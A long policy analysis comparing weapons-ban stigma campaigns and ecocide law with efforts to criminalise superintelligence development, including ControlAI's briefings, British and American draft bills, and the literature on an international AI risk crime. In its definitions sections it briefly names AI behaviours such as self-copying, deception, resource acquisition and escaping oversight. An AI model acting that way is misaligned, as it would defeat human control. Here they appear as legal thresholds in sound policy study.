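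| Weapon | Members of the treaty | Countries that stopped making it | Countries still listed as producers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antipersonnel landmines | 162 | About 40 | 12, of which four seem to be active |
| Cluster munitions | 112 | About 18 | 18, of which nine show new production |
| Nuclear weapons | More than 70 | None since the treaty | Nine |

Most of the countries that stopped making landmines also joined the treaty, so their manufacturers were obeying a law. The better evidence for a stigma effect comes from countries that stayed out. Landmine Monitor lists 12 of them. Eight are not known to be making mines, although they have never promised not to. The other four, India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea, apparently are making them.

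The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in 1992, five years before the treaty banning them. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named 47 American companies that had worked on mines or their parts, and 17 of them, including Motorola, agreed to stop without any law requiring it. But mine parts brought in a negligible share of Motorola's income, and the other 30 companies did not agree to stop.

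Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and the ones that fail to explode can kill people for decades. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, although the United States had not joined the treaty banning them. The company said that it relied on foreign buyers and that the political climate had made export approvals hard to get. The American government had recently held up deliveries to Saudi Arabia, whose forces had used Textron's weapons in Yemen. The stigma around cluster munitions probably influenced Textron's decision, mainly by making politicians reluctant to approve sales.

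Banks and investors played a part too. In 2018 HSBC sold its shares in Elbit Systems, an Israeli arms company, and said it did so because Elbit had just bought a manufacturer of cluster munitions. Campaigners had also been pressing HSBC to drop Elbit over its business with the Israeli army, so the bank may have had more than one motive. In 2020 Israel announced that its last known manufacturer of cluster munitions had stopped making them.

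Mines Action Canada reports that Israel has since resumed production under a three-year contract with the US Department of Defense, and that the United States intends to make the weapons itself in future. An arms company with a Pentagon order has less reason to care whether a bank in London objects to its work.

No member of the cluster munitions treaty has verifiably used, made or transferred the weapons since joining, and members have destroyed 1.49 million of them. This record partly reflects who joined, since governments that wanted cluster munitions could stay out, as Russia and Ukraine did.

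The nuclear ban has achieved much less. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt it, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away and none has given up its weapons. A few investors did respond. In January 2018 ABP, a very large Dutch pension fund, decided to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, citing changes in society, including at the international level. It dropped tobacco companies in the same decision, which suggests a general ethical review, with the new treaty as one influence among several. Together the two groups of shares were worth about €3.3 billion. Governments that want nuclear weapons will pay for them whether or not a pension fund holds the manufacturer's shares.

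### When members leave

Both of the older treaties have lost members since 2025. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said no state had ever withdrawn from a global humanitarian treaty before. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania then left the landmine treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. These five exits are the most from any humanitarian disarmament treaty, according to *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026).

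All five countries border Russia or its ally Belarus, and they gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as their reason. Finland has gone furthest. *Finland To Build A Million Landmines As Russian Threat Looms* (Newdick, 2026) reports that the government is moving to restart domestic production. At €100 each, the price given in *Finland to Purchase One Million Domestic Anti-Personnel Mines for €100 Million* (Militarnyi, 2026), the mines are a cheap way to defend a border more than 1,300 kilometres long. A Finnish manufacturer can now expect a large government order for a product that was illegal to make a year ago.

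Countries that stayed in the treaty, or never joined it, have also weakened the ban. Ukraine is still a member but has tried to suspend the treaty until the war ends, which the treaty does not allow. The United States broke its own 32-year moratorium on exporting antipersonnel mines when it sent them to Ukraine in late 2024. Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* says this undermined the stigma against the weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026) reports that the United States and Türkiye have also disclosed plans to send cluster munitions to Ukraine.

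Casualties have risen as well. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that at least 6,929 people were killed or injured in 2025, and says that new use, production and acquisition of mines contributed to the total. But casualties are a poor measure of whether the ban influences manufacturers, because improvised mines caused more of them in 2024 than any other type, and the armed groups that build mines in workshops have no shareholders to put pressure on them.

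The stigma seems to have been real despite these withdrawals, because 162 countries are still members, including three that joined recently, and the American export ban lasted 32 years. The norm seems to have held while mines appeared to have little military value, but it was not strong enough to stop Russia's neighbours from withdrawing once they thought they might need mines to survive. Commercial stigmas probably weaken in the same way. A bank that avoids coal mines when energy is cheap may lend to them again during a shortage.

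### Where stigma worked

Stigma seems to have worked best on companies that could stop making the product without losing much money. Motorola had other things to sell, and Textron's exports were already in trouble. Armies could usually replace landmines and cluster munitions with other weapons, at least until a large land war seemed near. Governments see no substitute for nuclear weapons, and stigma has changed some investors' portfolios but has not changed any country's nuclear arsenal.

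It also helped that outsiders could identify the companies involved. There is little ambiguity about whether a company makes cluster munitions, and only a few dozen countries ever had a manufacturer. Campaigners publish an annual survey that lists the producing countries, so a fund manager who wants to avoid the weapons knows which countries to check for manufacturers.

Banks and pension funds mattered where they were more exposed to criticism than the manufacturer. HSBC, unlike an arms company, has millions of ordinary customers. But their withdrawal could hurt only a company that needed private money or cared about its share price. The Pentagon's contract in Israel shows how easily a determined government can make up for the loss.

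Ecocide only partly meets these conditions. Mehta told GJIA that the definition deliberately sets a limit on harm rather than banning any activity or industry. She credits this with keeping fishing and mining companies involved in the discussion. It also means that nobody can list ecocide companies for banks to avoid, because whether a mine counts depends on how its owners run it and what they know. Cluster munitions are also easier to do without than mining, because the world will still need copper.

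Stigma would be more likely to change a particular practice than a whole industry. If engineers agreed that one design of waste dam was reckless and that a safer one cost only slightly more, a bank could refuse to finance the reckless design, and its staff could check a project against that rule in an afternoon. The company could still mine copper, so it would lose little by complying. An ecocide law could give such a rule moral force, but somebody would still have to write the rule, and banks could adopt it without waiting for the ICC.

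## Which parts of the strategy are AI safety campaigners already using?

Among the groups that want governments to restrain AI, ControlAI works most like Stop Ecocide. This non-profit, with fewer than 15 staff, wants countries to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities across most tasks. It believes such a system could wipe out humanity. Like Polly Higgins, who went to Pacific diplomats, ControlAI took its case directly to people with a say over the law, starting with the British Parliament.

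### Briefing politicians one at a time

ControlAI says that in November 2024 it began writing to British lawmakers it had never met, though other accounts give December. Its staff offer each politician a briefing on the risk of extinction and then ask them to sign a public statement. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), writes that many of these politicians had never heard of the risk before the meeting and left as supporters.

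By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, according to an assessment of the campaign by lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do good as cost-effectively as possible. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster and 32 in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. About three people did the parliamentary work. The signatories include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI, and range from John McDonnell on the left of the Labour Party to Sir Desmond Swayne on the right of the Conservatives.

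About 48.5% of the politicians who met ControlAI without already supporting it went on to sign. That is a high rate for strangers with an unfamiliar cause, but politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more open to the idea than colleagues who ignored the email. Dozens of others probably signed without a meeting, such as by replying to an email, because ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings, which would yield about 78 signatures at that rate.

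Public pressure contributed much less. ControlAI's British subscribers had sent lawmakers more than 10,000 emails, which lgonza credits with five to ten signatures. That is at least 1,000 emails per signature, whereas it took about two meetings to get one.

The statement is mild. It notes that Nobel laureates, scientists and AI company chiefs have called the risk of extinction a global priority, and adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", but does not ask for a ban or mention a crime. A politician can sign it and agree that other people are worried about extinction without necessarily sharing the worry. The 125 signatures are therefore good evidence that lawmakers will take the subject seriously, but they do little to show that lawmakers would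 vote for prison sentences.

ControlAI has started to ask for more than signatures. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who had signed the statement, proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill, drafted with ControlAI's help. The amendment would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, but the Commons had not considered it by early May. The House of Lords has also held two debates on superintelligence. Westminster Brief records a Lords debate in which one peer urged the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement against it.

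The method seems to work in other countries too. One staff member in Canada met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and the Canadian Parliament held several hearings on the subject. In the United States, the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff briefed 18 members of Congress and people in more than 90 congressional offices. Miotti wants ControlAI to have a presence in every G7 country. Stop Ecocide courted small island countries because each has a full vote at the ICC, but ControlAI needs rich and powerful countries because it wants a coalition strong enough to use inspections and sanctions.

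### Is that fast for a British campaign?

The assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, chosen for variety in method, size and political setting. It records how many people each campaign signed up, how long that took and how many staff the campaign had. It also rates how much each campaign asked of its supporters and how new its cause was.

The authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that ControlAI staff helped to found and that works with ControlAI. ControlAI also provided some of their data and commented on the draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism, but their conclusion that ControlAI deserves more funding favors their partner.

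Two of the eight campaigns are hard to compare with the rest because they did not mainly recruit members of parliament. The Palestine Solidarity Campaign signed up 1,152 local councillors in about two months, and Greenpeace collected pledges from 223,737 voters. The table gives figures for the other six, with yearly rates calculated from the study's totals.

| Campaign | Cause | Politicians | Time taken | Average per year | Staff on parliamentary work |
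|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | AI regulation | 125 | 16 months | 94 | About 3 |
| The Big Ask | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 10–20 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 3–5 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 1–2 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | Opposing net zero policies | About 50 | 3 years | 17 | 0.5–2, informal |
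| Conservative Environment Network | Environmental principles | 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 3–5 |
| Results UK | Ending poverty | 375 | 40 years | 9 | 6–8 |

ControlAI comes second to the Big Ask, the Friends of the Earth campaign that led to Britain's Climate Change Act, but ControlAI had far fewer people. It also started with fewer advantages than the People's Pledge. Polls showed 61% support for the referendum the People's Pledge sought before that campaign began, and Boris Johnson signed the pledge within ten days of its launch. When ControlAI began, only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, had signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

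ControlAI's lead over the People's Pledge disappears if one counts only MPs. Its Westminster signatories were split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, so about 46 were MPs, or roughly 35 a year, compared with 87 for the People's Pledge. MPs are harder to recruit than peers, who never face an election, and MPs have more influence over whether a bill passes.

The claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than any comparable campaign is also doubtful. ControlAI gained about 31 signatures a year for each person doing parliamentary work, while Zero Hour gained between 22 and 45, although it also had volunteers. The study rates what ControlAI asked of politicians as a "high" commitment, which seems too high for signing a statement that the government should do what it had already promised.

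The speed of collecting signatures may not be the most useful measure of a campaign. The Big Ask's signatures were on a parliamentary motion, which commits an MP to very little. But the campaign also had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing letters, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the launch. ControlAI has shown that three people can collect signatures quickly, but not yet that signatures will produce a law without a large public movement. The ecocide campaign's record is not encouraging, since it has many endorsements but few new laws.

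### Who gets to see ministers

ControlAI spends most of its time with backbenchers, while AI companies meet ministers. In official records from late 2024 to the end of 2025, lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between ministers and the industry or its allies, and about one with ControlAI. Of the 530 meetings, 314 were with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy. That is about five a week, and ControlAI had none there. Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind met the department's ministers 37 times, compared with 28 meetings for all non-industry groups combined.

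The comparison is imperfect, according to the study itself, because ControlAI was targeting parliament and did brief officials in the prime minister's office. Ministers are also supposed to meet companies. Still, the British government controls most of parliament's time, so a campaign that wins over backbenchers but not ministers can usually get a debate but rarely a law. Stop Ecocide has the same problem with oil-producing states, but got around it by recruiting governments with no large polluters to protect.

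### The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill

On 8 September 2026 Sobel introduced a bill that goes much further than the statement. According to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*, ControlAI had written it with Daniel Greenberg, an experienced parliamentary lawyer, and had been offering it to any lawmaker willing to put it forward. The details below are from ControlAI's draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*. Its definition is almost word for word the same as the one in the version Sobel introduced, which Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* quotes.

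The bill defines superintelligence by the threat it poses to the state, not by how its intelligence compares with a person's. A system counts if it could seriously damage the security of the United Kingdom because it can disable, evade or take over from the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

People may not know that a system can do this until it is too late, so the bill also covers steps that might lead to it. It lists "precursor skills" that a system can carry out without meaningful human direction, such as hacking into networks, manipulating people into harmful acts, acquiring money and developing weapons. It treats automated AI research, where AI systems do much of the work of improving AI, as a "precursor accelerant".

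| Offence | State of mind required | Maximum penalty for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Developing superintelligence, or helping to | Intention, or reckless disregard of the risk | Life in prison |
| Deploying or operating it | Intention | Life in prison |
| Automating AI research | Intention | Life in prison |
| Ignoring the precautions that the government sets for developers | None, but a reasonable excuse is a defence | A fine |
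| Hiding information from the government | Intention to conceal | Two years in prison |

A company that commits one of the three most serious offences could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and more for each day the offence continues. The court must also confiscate the models, data and computers involved and destroy them, unless it needs them as evidence.

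A person is reckless under the bill if their work carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence and they went ahead, or gave the risk too little thought, when a reasonable person with the same knowledge and resources would have stopped. Recklessness is easier to prove than the knowledge that the Panel's definition of ecocide requires. The head of an AI laboratory who never considered the danger could be guilty. Heller wanted a similar test for one part of the ecocide definition.

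Two further rules help the prosecutor. If the work materially improved one of the precursor skills, the court presumes that a substantial risk existed. If the developer ignored a required precaution relevant to the risk, that is enough to establish recklessness unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a London security company trains an AI model to break into computer networks without human direction, so that hospitals can find their own weak points. Under ControlAI's draft bill, work designed to improve that skill counts as helping to develop superintelligence, even if the company has no such aim. Good intentions and compliance with a voluntary code are no defence. On a plain reading, the company's technical director has committed an offence that carries a life sentence. The draft leaves out the weighing of harm against benefit that Heller disliked in the Panel's text, and this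 example shows what can happen without it.

The offence of automating AI research is similarly broad. A prosecutor could prove it without showing that superintelligence was near, so it would probably affect companies sooner than the main ban.

Junior staff could also be liable. Anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence is treated as having committed it. To avoid liability, an engineer would have to show that she did not intend to contribute, could not reasonably have known that she was contributing, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The ICC's test for assisting a crime is much harder for a prosecutor to meet, because it requires proof that the person acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

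The bill looks better on enforcement. Large suppliers of computing power would have to keep a register of their customers and report suspicious use. Inspectors could enter a laboratory and test its systems, and the government could suspend risky work for up to six months at a time. Whistleblowers who acted in good faith would have immunity. Research on corporate crime found the most consistent effects when governments combined several measures like these, so the inspections might do more to change behaviour than the life sentences.

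The bill applies only to work in the United Kingdom, including work directed from abroad. A company that trained its models entirely in Texas could continue. The bill therefore also requires the government to seek a worldwide ban, with at least two ministerial meetings a year on the subject.

### The government's answer

The government refused to support the bill on the day Sobel introduced it. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that the government did not think a ban was the "right approach" but was exploring narrower measures against threats to national security. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind a week later, and that the government repeated its answer.

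That letter is better evidence of support than the 125 signatures because it backs a specific ban. If most of the 70 had also signed ControlAI's statement, at least a third of the statement's Westminster signatories were willing to move from supporting regulation to supporting prohibition within a few months. Even with the letter, ControlAI has the support of perhaps one in twenty members of the two houses.

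Sobel's bill is a private member's bill, proposed by a backbencher rather than the government. Such bills rarely pass, because they get little parliamentary time. MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes that MPs often propose them to draw attention to an issue. Sobel's bill appears not to have had its second reading, when MPs first debate a bill's principles.

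The government hasn't settled on an alternative. Ministers want Britain to be a leader on AI rules but struggle to agree on how far those rules should go, according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026). Meanwhile, ControlAI's supporters keep raising the subject. In November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who signed the statement, was preparing to lead a debate that *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes as the first on the subject. That is a slight exaggeration, since *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (Parallel Parliament, 2025) records an earlier one, in which Iqbal Mohamed and other MPs discussed AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber.

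### The Sanders and Casar bill

Fifteen days after Sobel, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, introduced his own ban with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state forces a company to dissolve. In their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The summary doesn't state what a defendant must have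 known, but it applies the penalties to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules, which suggests that the conduct must be deliberate.

The bill's definition has two branches. One covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which is close to ControlAI's idea. The other compares AI with people, and accounts of it differ. The sponsors' summary covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes the bill as covering systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. A system about as capable as an ordinary professional in many fields would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under Stan's description. AI companies would need to know which applies, because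 their staff would risk 20 years in prison.

The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10^25 computing operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and rules. A large company could easily reach that threshold, since a cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without interruption, would do so in less than 12 days. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to deceive people or to help design biological weapons.

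Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself. Their support means more than Stop Ecocide's business endorsements, because these people work for companies the ban would hurt.

Some natural allies were wary, though. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but said that "a more measured approach is necessary". Large environmental organisations were similarly wary of Higgins.

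The bill has almost no chance in the current Congress. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives it "long odds" because Republicans control both chambers and lawmakers have struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Trump describes AI as a race with China and told the United Nations that he opposes any "globalist scheme" to control it. If Congress hasn't passed the bill by early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. But opinion on the issue doesn't split strictly along party lines. Sanders spoke about AI in September at a conference that Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, also attended.

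### Statements by prominent people

Other campaigners have concentrated on endorsements from public figures. More than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines when it launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025. The call asks governments to agree on things that AI must never do, and to back the agreement with strong enforcement. Its suggested red lines include AI systems that copy themselves without permission and AI control of nuclear weapons. It set a deadline of the end of 2026, which governments now look certain to miss.

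A month later the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Well over 100,000 people have signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

These statements do for AI roughly what the IUCN motion and the "Earth Protectors" did for ecocide. They make the idea look respectable and show nervous politicians that they wouldn't be alone in supporting it. The Future of Life Institute's statement includes a clear demand, while ControlAI's does not. But neither text includes a proposal for a new crime, and a diplomat couldn't submit either one to a treaty body in its current form.

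### Two missing steps

Campaigners have not agreed on a definition of what they want to ban. Sobel's amendment, which ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* quotes, adds a third definition to those in the two bills. It covers systems that can compromise national security without human direction, escape human oversight and upset international stability. The definitions would lead to different results in court. A system that matched people at most office work but could not resist the police would break the ban as Sanders and Casar summarise it, but not ControlAI's. A narrow hacking system that could cripple the British armed forces might break ControlAI's ban while falling well short of human ability in most fields.

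Stop Ecocide avoided this problem by taking the Panel's text everywhere. ControlAI wrote its own text with the help of a respected lawyer. That was quicker and let ControlAI choose the wording, but a government that receives the draft knows it comes from a group committed to a ban. An outside panel might also have objected to how the draft treats the London security company.

No government has taken up the proposals either. Sobel belongs to Britain's governing party but does not speak for it, and Sanders and Casar are in opposition. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, wants Britain to put AI safety on the agenda when it chairs the G20, the group of large economies, in 2027. That would let ministers raise the subject with other governments, but they would first have to agree to put it on the agenda.

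| Step | Ecocide | AI | Is it in place for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small organisation devoted to the cause | Stop Ecocide International | ControlAI | Yes |
| Public supporters | "Earth Protectors", whose payments helped fund the diplomacy | ControlAI's mailing list of more than 200,000; the Statement on Superintelligence | Yes |
| Prominent endorsements | Business leaders, religious groups, the IUCN motion | Global Call for AI Red Lines; AI scientists and company staff | Yes |
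| An independently commissioned definition | The Panel's text of June 2021 | ControlAI's own draft; differing definitions in each proposal | Missing |
| Support from lawmakers | The Ecocide Alliance and party programmes | 125 signatures in the UK; briefings in Canada, Germany and the US | Yes, but mostly for regulation |
| National laws | France, Belgium and Mauritius since 2021 | The Sobel bill and the Sanders and Casar bill | Proposed, none passed |
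| A sponsor state | Vanuatu, joined by Fiji and Samoa | None | Missing |
| A formal proposal for an international crime | Submitted to the ICC in September 2024 | None; campaigners ask for a treaty or a ban | Missing, since it needs a sponsor state |

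## Could an international AI risk crime be won in the same way?

No government has proposed an international crime of endangering humanity with AI. A few researchers have suggested one, usually briefly, but none has drafted a text that a state could submit to the ICC.

### What researchers have proposed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, wrote a draft treaty to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The treaty would leave punishment to each country, whose own agency would penalise people for banned AI research. But in a footnote MIRI adds that governments may wish to explore extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI at the expense of the people of Earth". (ASI is artificial superintelligence.)

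Read literally, this would apply to almost nobody. The leading laboratories say they are building advanced AI for everyone's benefit, so a prosecutor would struggle to prove that a researcher meant to build it at humanity's expense. Higgins had the same trouble with polluters, who seldom intend to damage the environment. *International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* proposes a crime of "omnicide" and a special convention against it, but omnicide is the intentional destruction of humanity, so the proposal has the same limit. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested adding something like manslaughter, for people who run a high risk of destroying humanity, but did not expect any such law until states had made it a crime to strike first with nuclear weapons.

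The political theorist Catriona McKinnon had already worked out a version of the crime that covers recklessness. *Endangering Humanity* (2017) defines "postericide" as intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". McKinnon compares it to drunk driving, where a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the driver was about to hit someone, only that he had more alcohol in his blood than the law allows. In a postericide trial, the court would ask whether the defendant's conduct was of a type that creates or worsens a mechanism capable of wiping people out.

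McKinnon says that international criminal law has no precedent for a crime of endangerment. This is slightly overstated, since the Panel took its focus on danger from the existing environmental war crime. Her comparison with drunk driving has a bigger problem, because legislators set the alcohol limit by looking at who crashes, and there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to set an equivalent limit.

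She doesn't claim that AI developers are guilty of postericide. She lists AI among the technological dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory than for climate change, and both of her worked examples are about the climate. She also relies on a test from the philosopher Henry Shue, which allows people to disregard the exact probability of a massive loss if they understand well how it would come about, the conditions for it are building up, and preventing it would not cost too much. Climate change arguably passes. Whether AI passes depends largely on how well anyone understands how a system would escape human control, and experts disagree about that.

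In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, Oscar Pearce, a research officer at the Australian National University, imagines that states have agreed to limit AI development and asks who would make companies obey. Weapons inspectorates deal mainly with governments, but most advanced AI comes from private firms, so he recommends studying the ICC, the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on individuals. A treaty could copy the ICC's rule that national courts get the first chance to try a case. It could also copy members' detailed duties to help with investigations, because a single violation might involve a company in one country, engineers in another and a data centre in a third.

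Pearce himself has serious doubts. The ICC can't try companies, and people may think that exceeding a limit on AI development is far less heinous than genocide. He also thinks states are unlikely to put dangerous AI development under an international criminal court at all. He argues for copying some of the court's machinery, which is more modest than asking the court to take on a new crime.

### How the two causes compare

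Ecocide is the easier cause on four of the five conditions in this table.

| Condition | Ecocide | AI catastrophe | Easier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Poisoned rivers and cleared forests | None yet on the scale that campaigners fear | Ecocide |
| Agreement among experts | Scientists can measure the damage; lawyers dispute the wording | Experts disagree about how likely it is | Ecocide |
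| A wronged group of states | Pacific islands | None, since the danger would fall on everyone | Ecocide |
| ICC membership | Much of the damage happens in member states | The US and China, where most development happens, are outside | Ecocide |
| Actors who must change | Thousands of companies in many industries | A handful of developers and chip suppliers | AI |

The ICC's four crimes all cover acts that had already happened on a terrible scale when states agreed to punish them. Ečer could point to an occupied Europe, but an AI campaigner has to ask a foreign ministry to criminalise something that has no victims yet. A smaller disaster could change this quickly, and MIRI's *Summary* of its proposed agreement includes "an alarming crisis or near miss" among the developments that might make governments act. But campaigners can't control whether or when one happens, and the crime is meant to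 prevent the larger disaster.

Expert opinion is more favourable to AI campaigners than the word "disagreement" suggests. Pearce writes that a majority of surveyed experts put the chance of AI causing human extinction at 10% or more. That is at the top of the range that Katja Grace and colleagues found in a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something about as bad. Still, a minister who wants to do nothing can find distinguished scientists to support him. In Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, the British government answered that people still debate how to define superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it.

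*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal paper, argues that international law obliges governments to take precautions against a potential threat to human existence even without scientific consensus, and that their duty to protect life includes having criminal laws that do so. It also rejects the excuse that nobody could have foreseen what an AI system would do. It argues that developers should bear more responsibility, not less, if they know they can't predict a system's effects and carry on despite a grave risk.

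That is a good moral argument, but it doesn't fit the ecocide model well. Under the Panel's definition, the defendant must know that severe damage is substantially likely. The head of an AI laboratory who says "I have no idea how dangerous this is" lacks that knowledge. Convicting her would require a standard closer to recklessness, which most of the states that negotiated the Rome Statute opposed.

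The lack of a wronged group of states may be the biggest obstacle for a campaign, because sponsors come from such groups. Vanuatu could say that other countries' emissions were drowning it. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think-tank, argued that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology that nobody can control. If that is right, 193 governments have the same reason to act, and each can wait for another to go first. Countries without a major AI developer have a grievance, since they would share the danger but get little of the profit and have no say. None has yet made this grievance the centre of its foreign policy, as the Pacific islands did with climate change.

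The absence of large countries from the ICC is a bigger problem for an AI risk crime than for ecocide. An American mining executive might face trial for poisoning a river in a member state that had accepted the ecocide amendment. An American who trains an AI model in Texas has done nothing on a member's territory, and judges would probably reject the argument that a danger to everyone happens everywhere.

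One exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Britain is a member of the court, though it could decline to ratify the amendment. Another is the Dutch company ASML, which according to MIRI is the only maker of the machines that produce most AI chips. The Netherlands is also a member. But the ICC's test for assisting a crime requires that the accused meant to facilitate it, and ASML's managers intend to sell machines, not to facilitate a crime. The Dutch government could do much more through export licensing than by indicting them.

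### Few developers, but no room for a holdout

An AI campaign would clearly be easier in one respect, because it would have fewer people to influence. David Luan, who then led an AI research laboratory at Amazon, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge computing budget to develop one of the most advanced models. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. By contrast, the companies that might commit ecocide include miners, oil producers, loggers, fishing fleets and chemical manufacturers in nearly every country.

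The stigma effect could be stronger for AI than for ecocide, because frontier researchers can find other work and many of them know one another. If even a few dozen refused to take part in work that the law defined as an international crime, a laboratory's leaders would notice. The threat would also be easy to communicate, because so few people need to hear it.

The same concentration has a drawback. If an AI risk crime stops two of three leading laboratories, the third may still build the dangerous system, perhaps a little later. By contrast, an ecocide law that persuades half of the world's mining companies to build safer dams would greatly reduce the number of rivers poisoned. In *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, MIRI compares a single superintelligence built outside the treaty to a mass thermonuclear exchange. On that view, a crime that binds only willing countries can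 at best delay such a system.

The number of developers may not stay small. MIRI expects better algorithms and hardware to make dangerous systems cheaper to train, so it wants to restrict some research as well as large training runs. If a campaign took ten years, the resulting law could have to deter many more people.

### Writing a definition that a court could use

In September 2025, Katalina Hernández, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, described the drafting problem in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a post on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. She criticized proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks, because campaigners often defined it as whatever AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. She argued that a law defined by its outcome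 can't take effect until the outcome has happened, and that no one would survive extinction to enforce it.

Her objection isn't quite right. A court could in principle apply a ban on what *could* lead to extinction before any disaster, because the crime is creating the danger. Mackintosh and the rest of the Panel defined ecocide this way. Proving the danger would be harder for AI, though. Engineers can calculate whether a waste dam is likely to fail, but there is no accepted way to calculate whether an AI model is likely to escape control. Both sides at a trial would therefore bring eminent scientists, and the defence would need only to raise a reasonable doubt.

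Hernández wants the law to ban specific steps that come before the danger. Her model is nuclear weapons, where rules refer to 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. These figures come from inspection practice and export controls, not from treaty bans, but a factory manager can still tell from them whether the rules affect him. For AI, she suggests banning, for example, systems that can copy themselves without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Anyone who built such a system would be liable, whatever they had intended.

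She expects that if safety researchers don't write these thresholds, policymakers will use whatever is easiest to measure, probably computing power. Company lawyers would then plan around it, much as multinationals stay just inside tax law. She says it would be unacceptable for an AGI ban to be "80% avoided".

Strict liability would fit the ICC as poorly in an AI risk crime as it did in Higgins's first definition of ecocide. It is common in national safety law, where the usual penalty is a fine, but Hernández fears that companies would treat fines as a cost of doing business. The stricter the liability, the harder it is to justify prison terms long enough to deter people.

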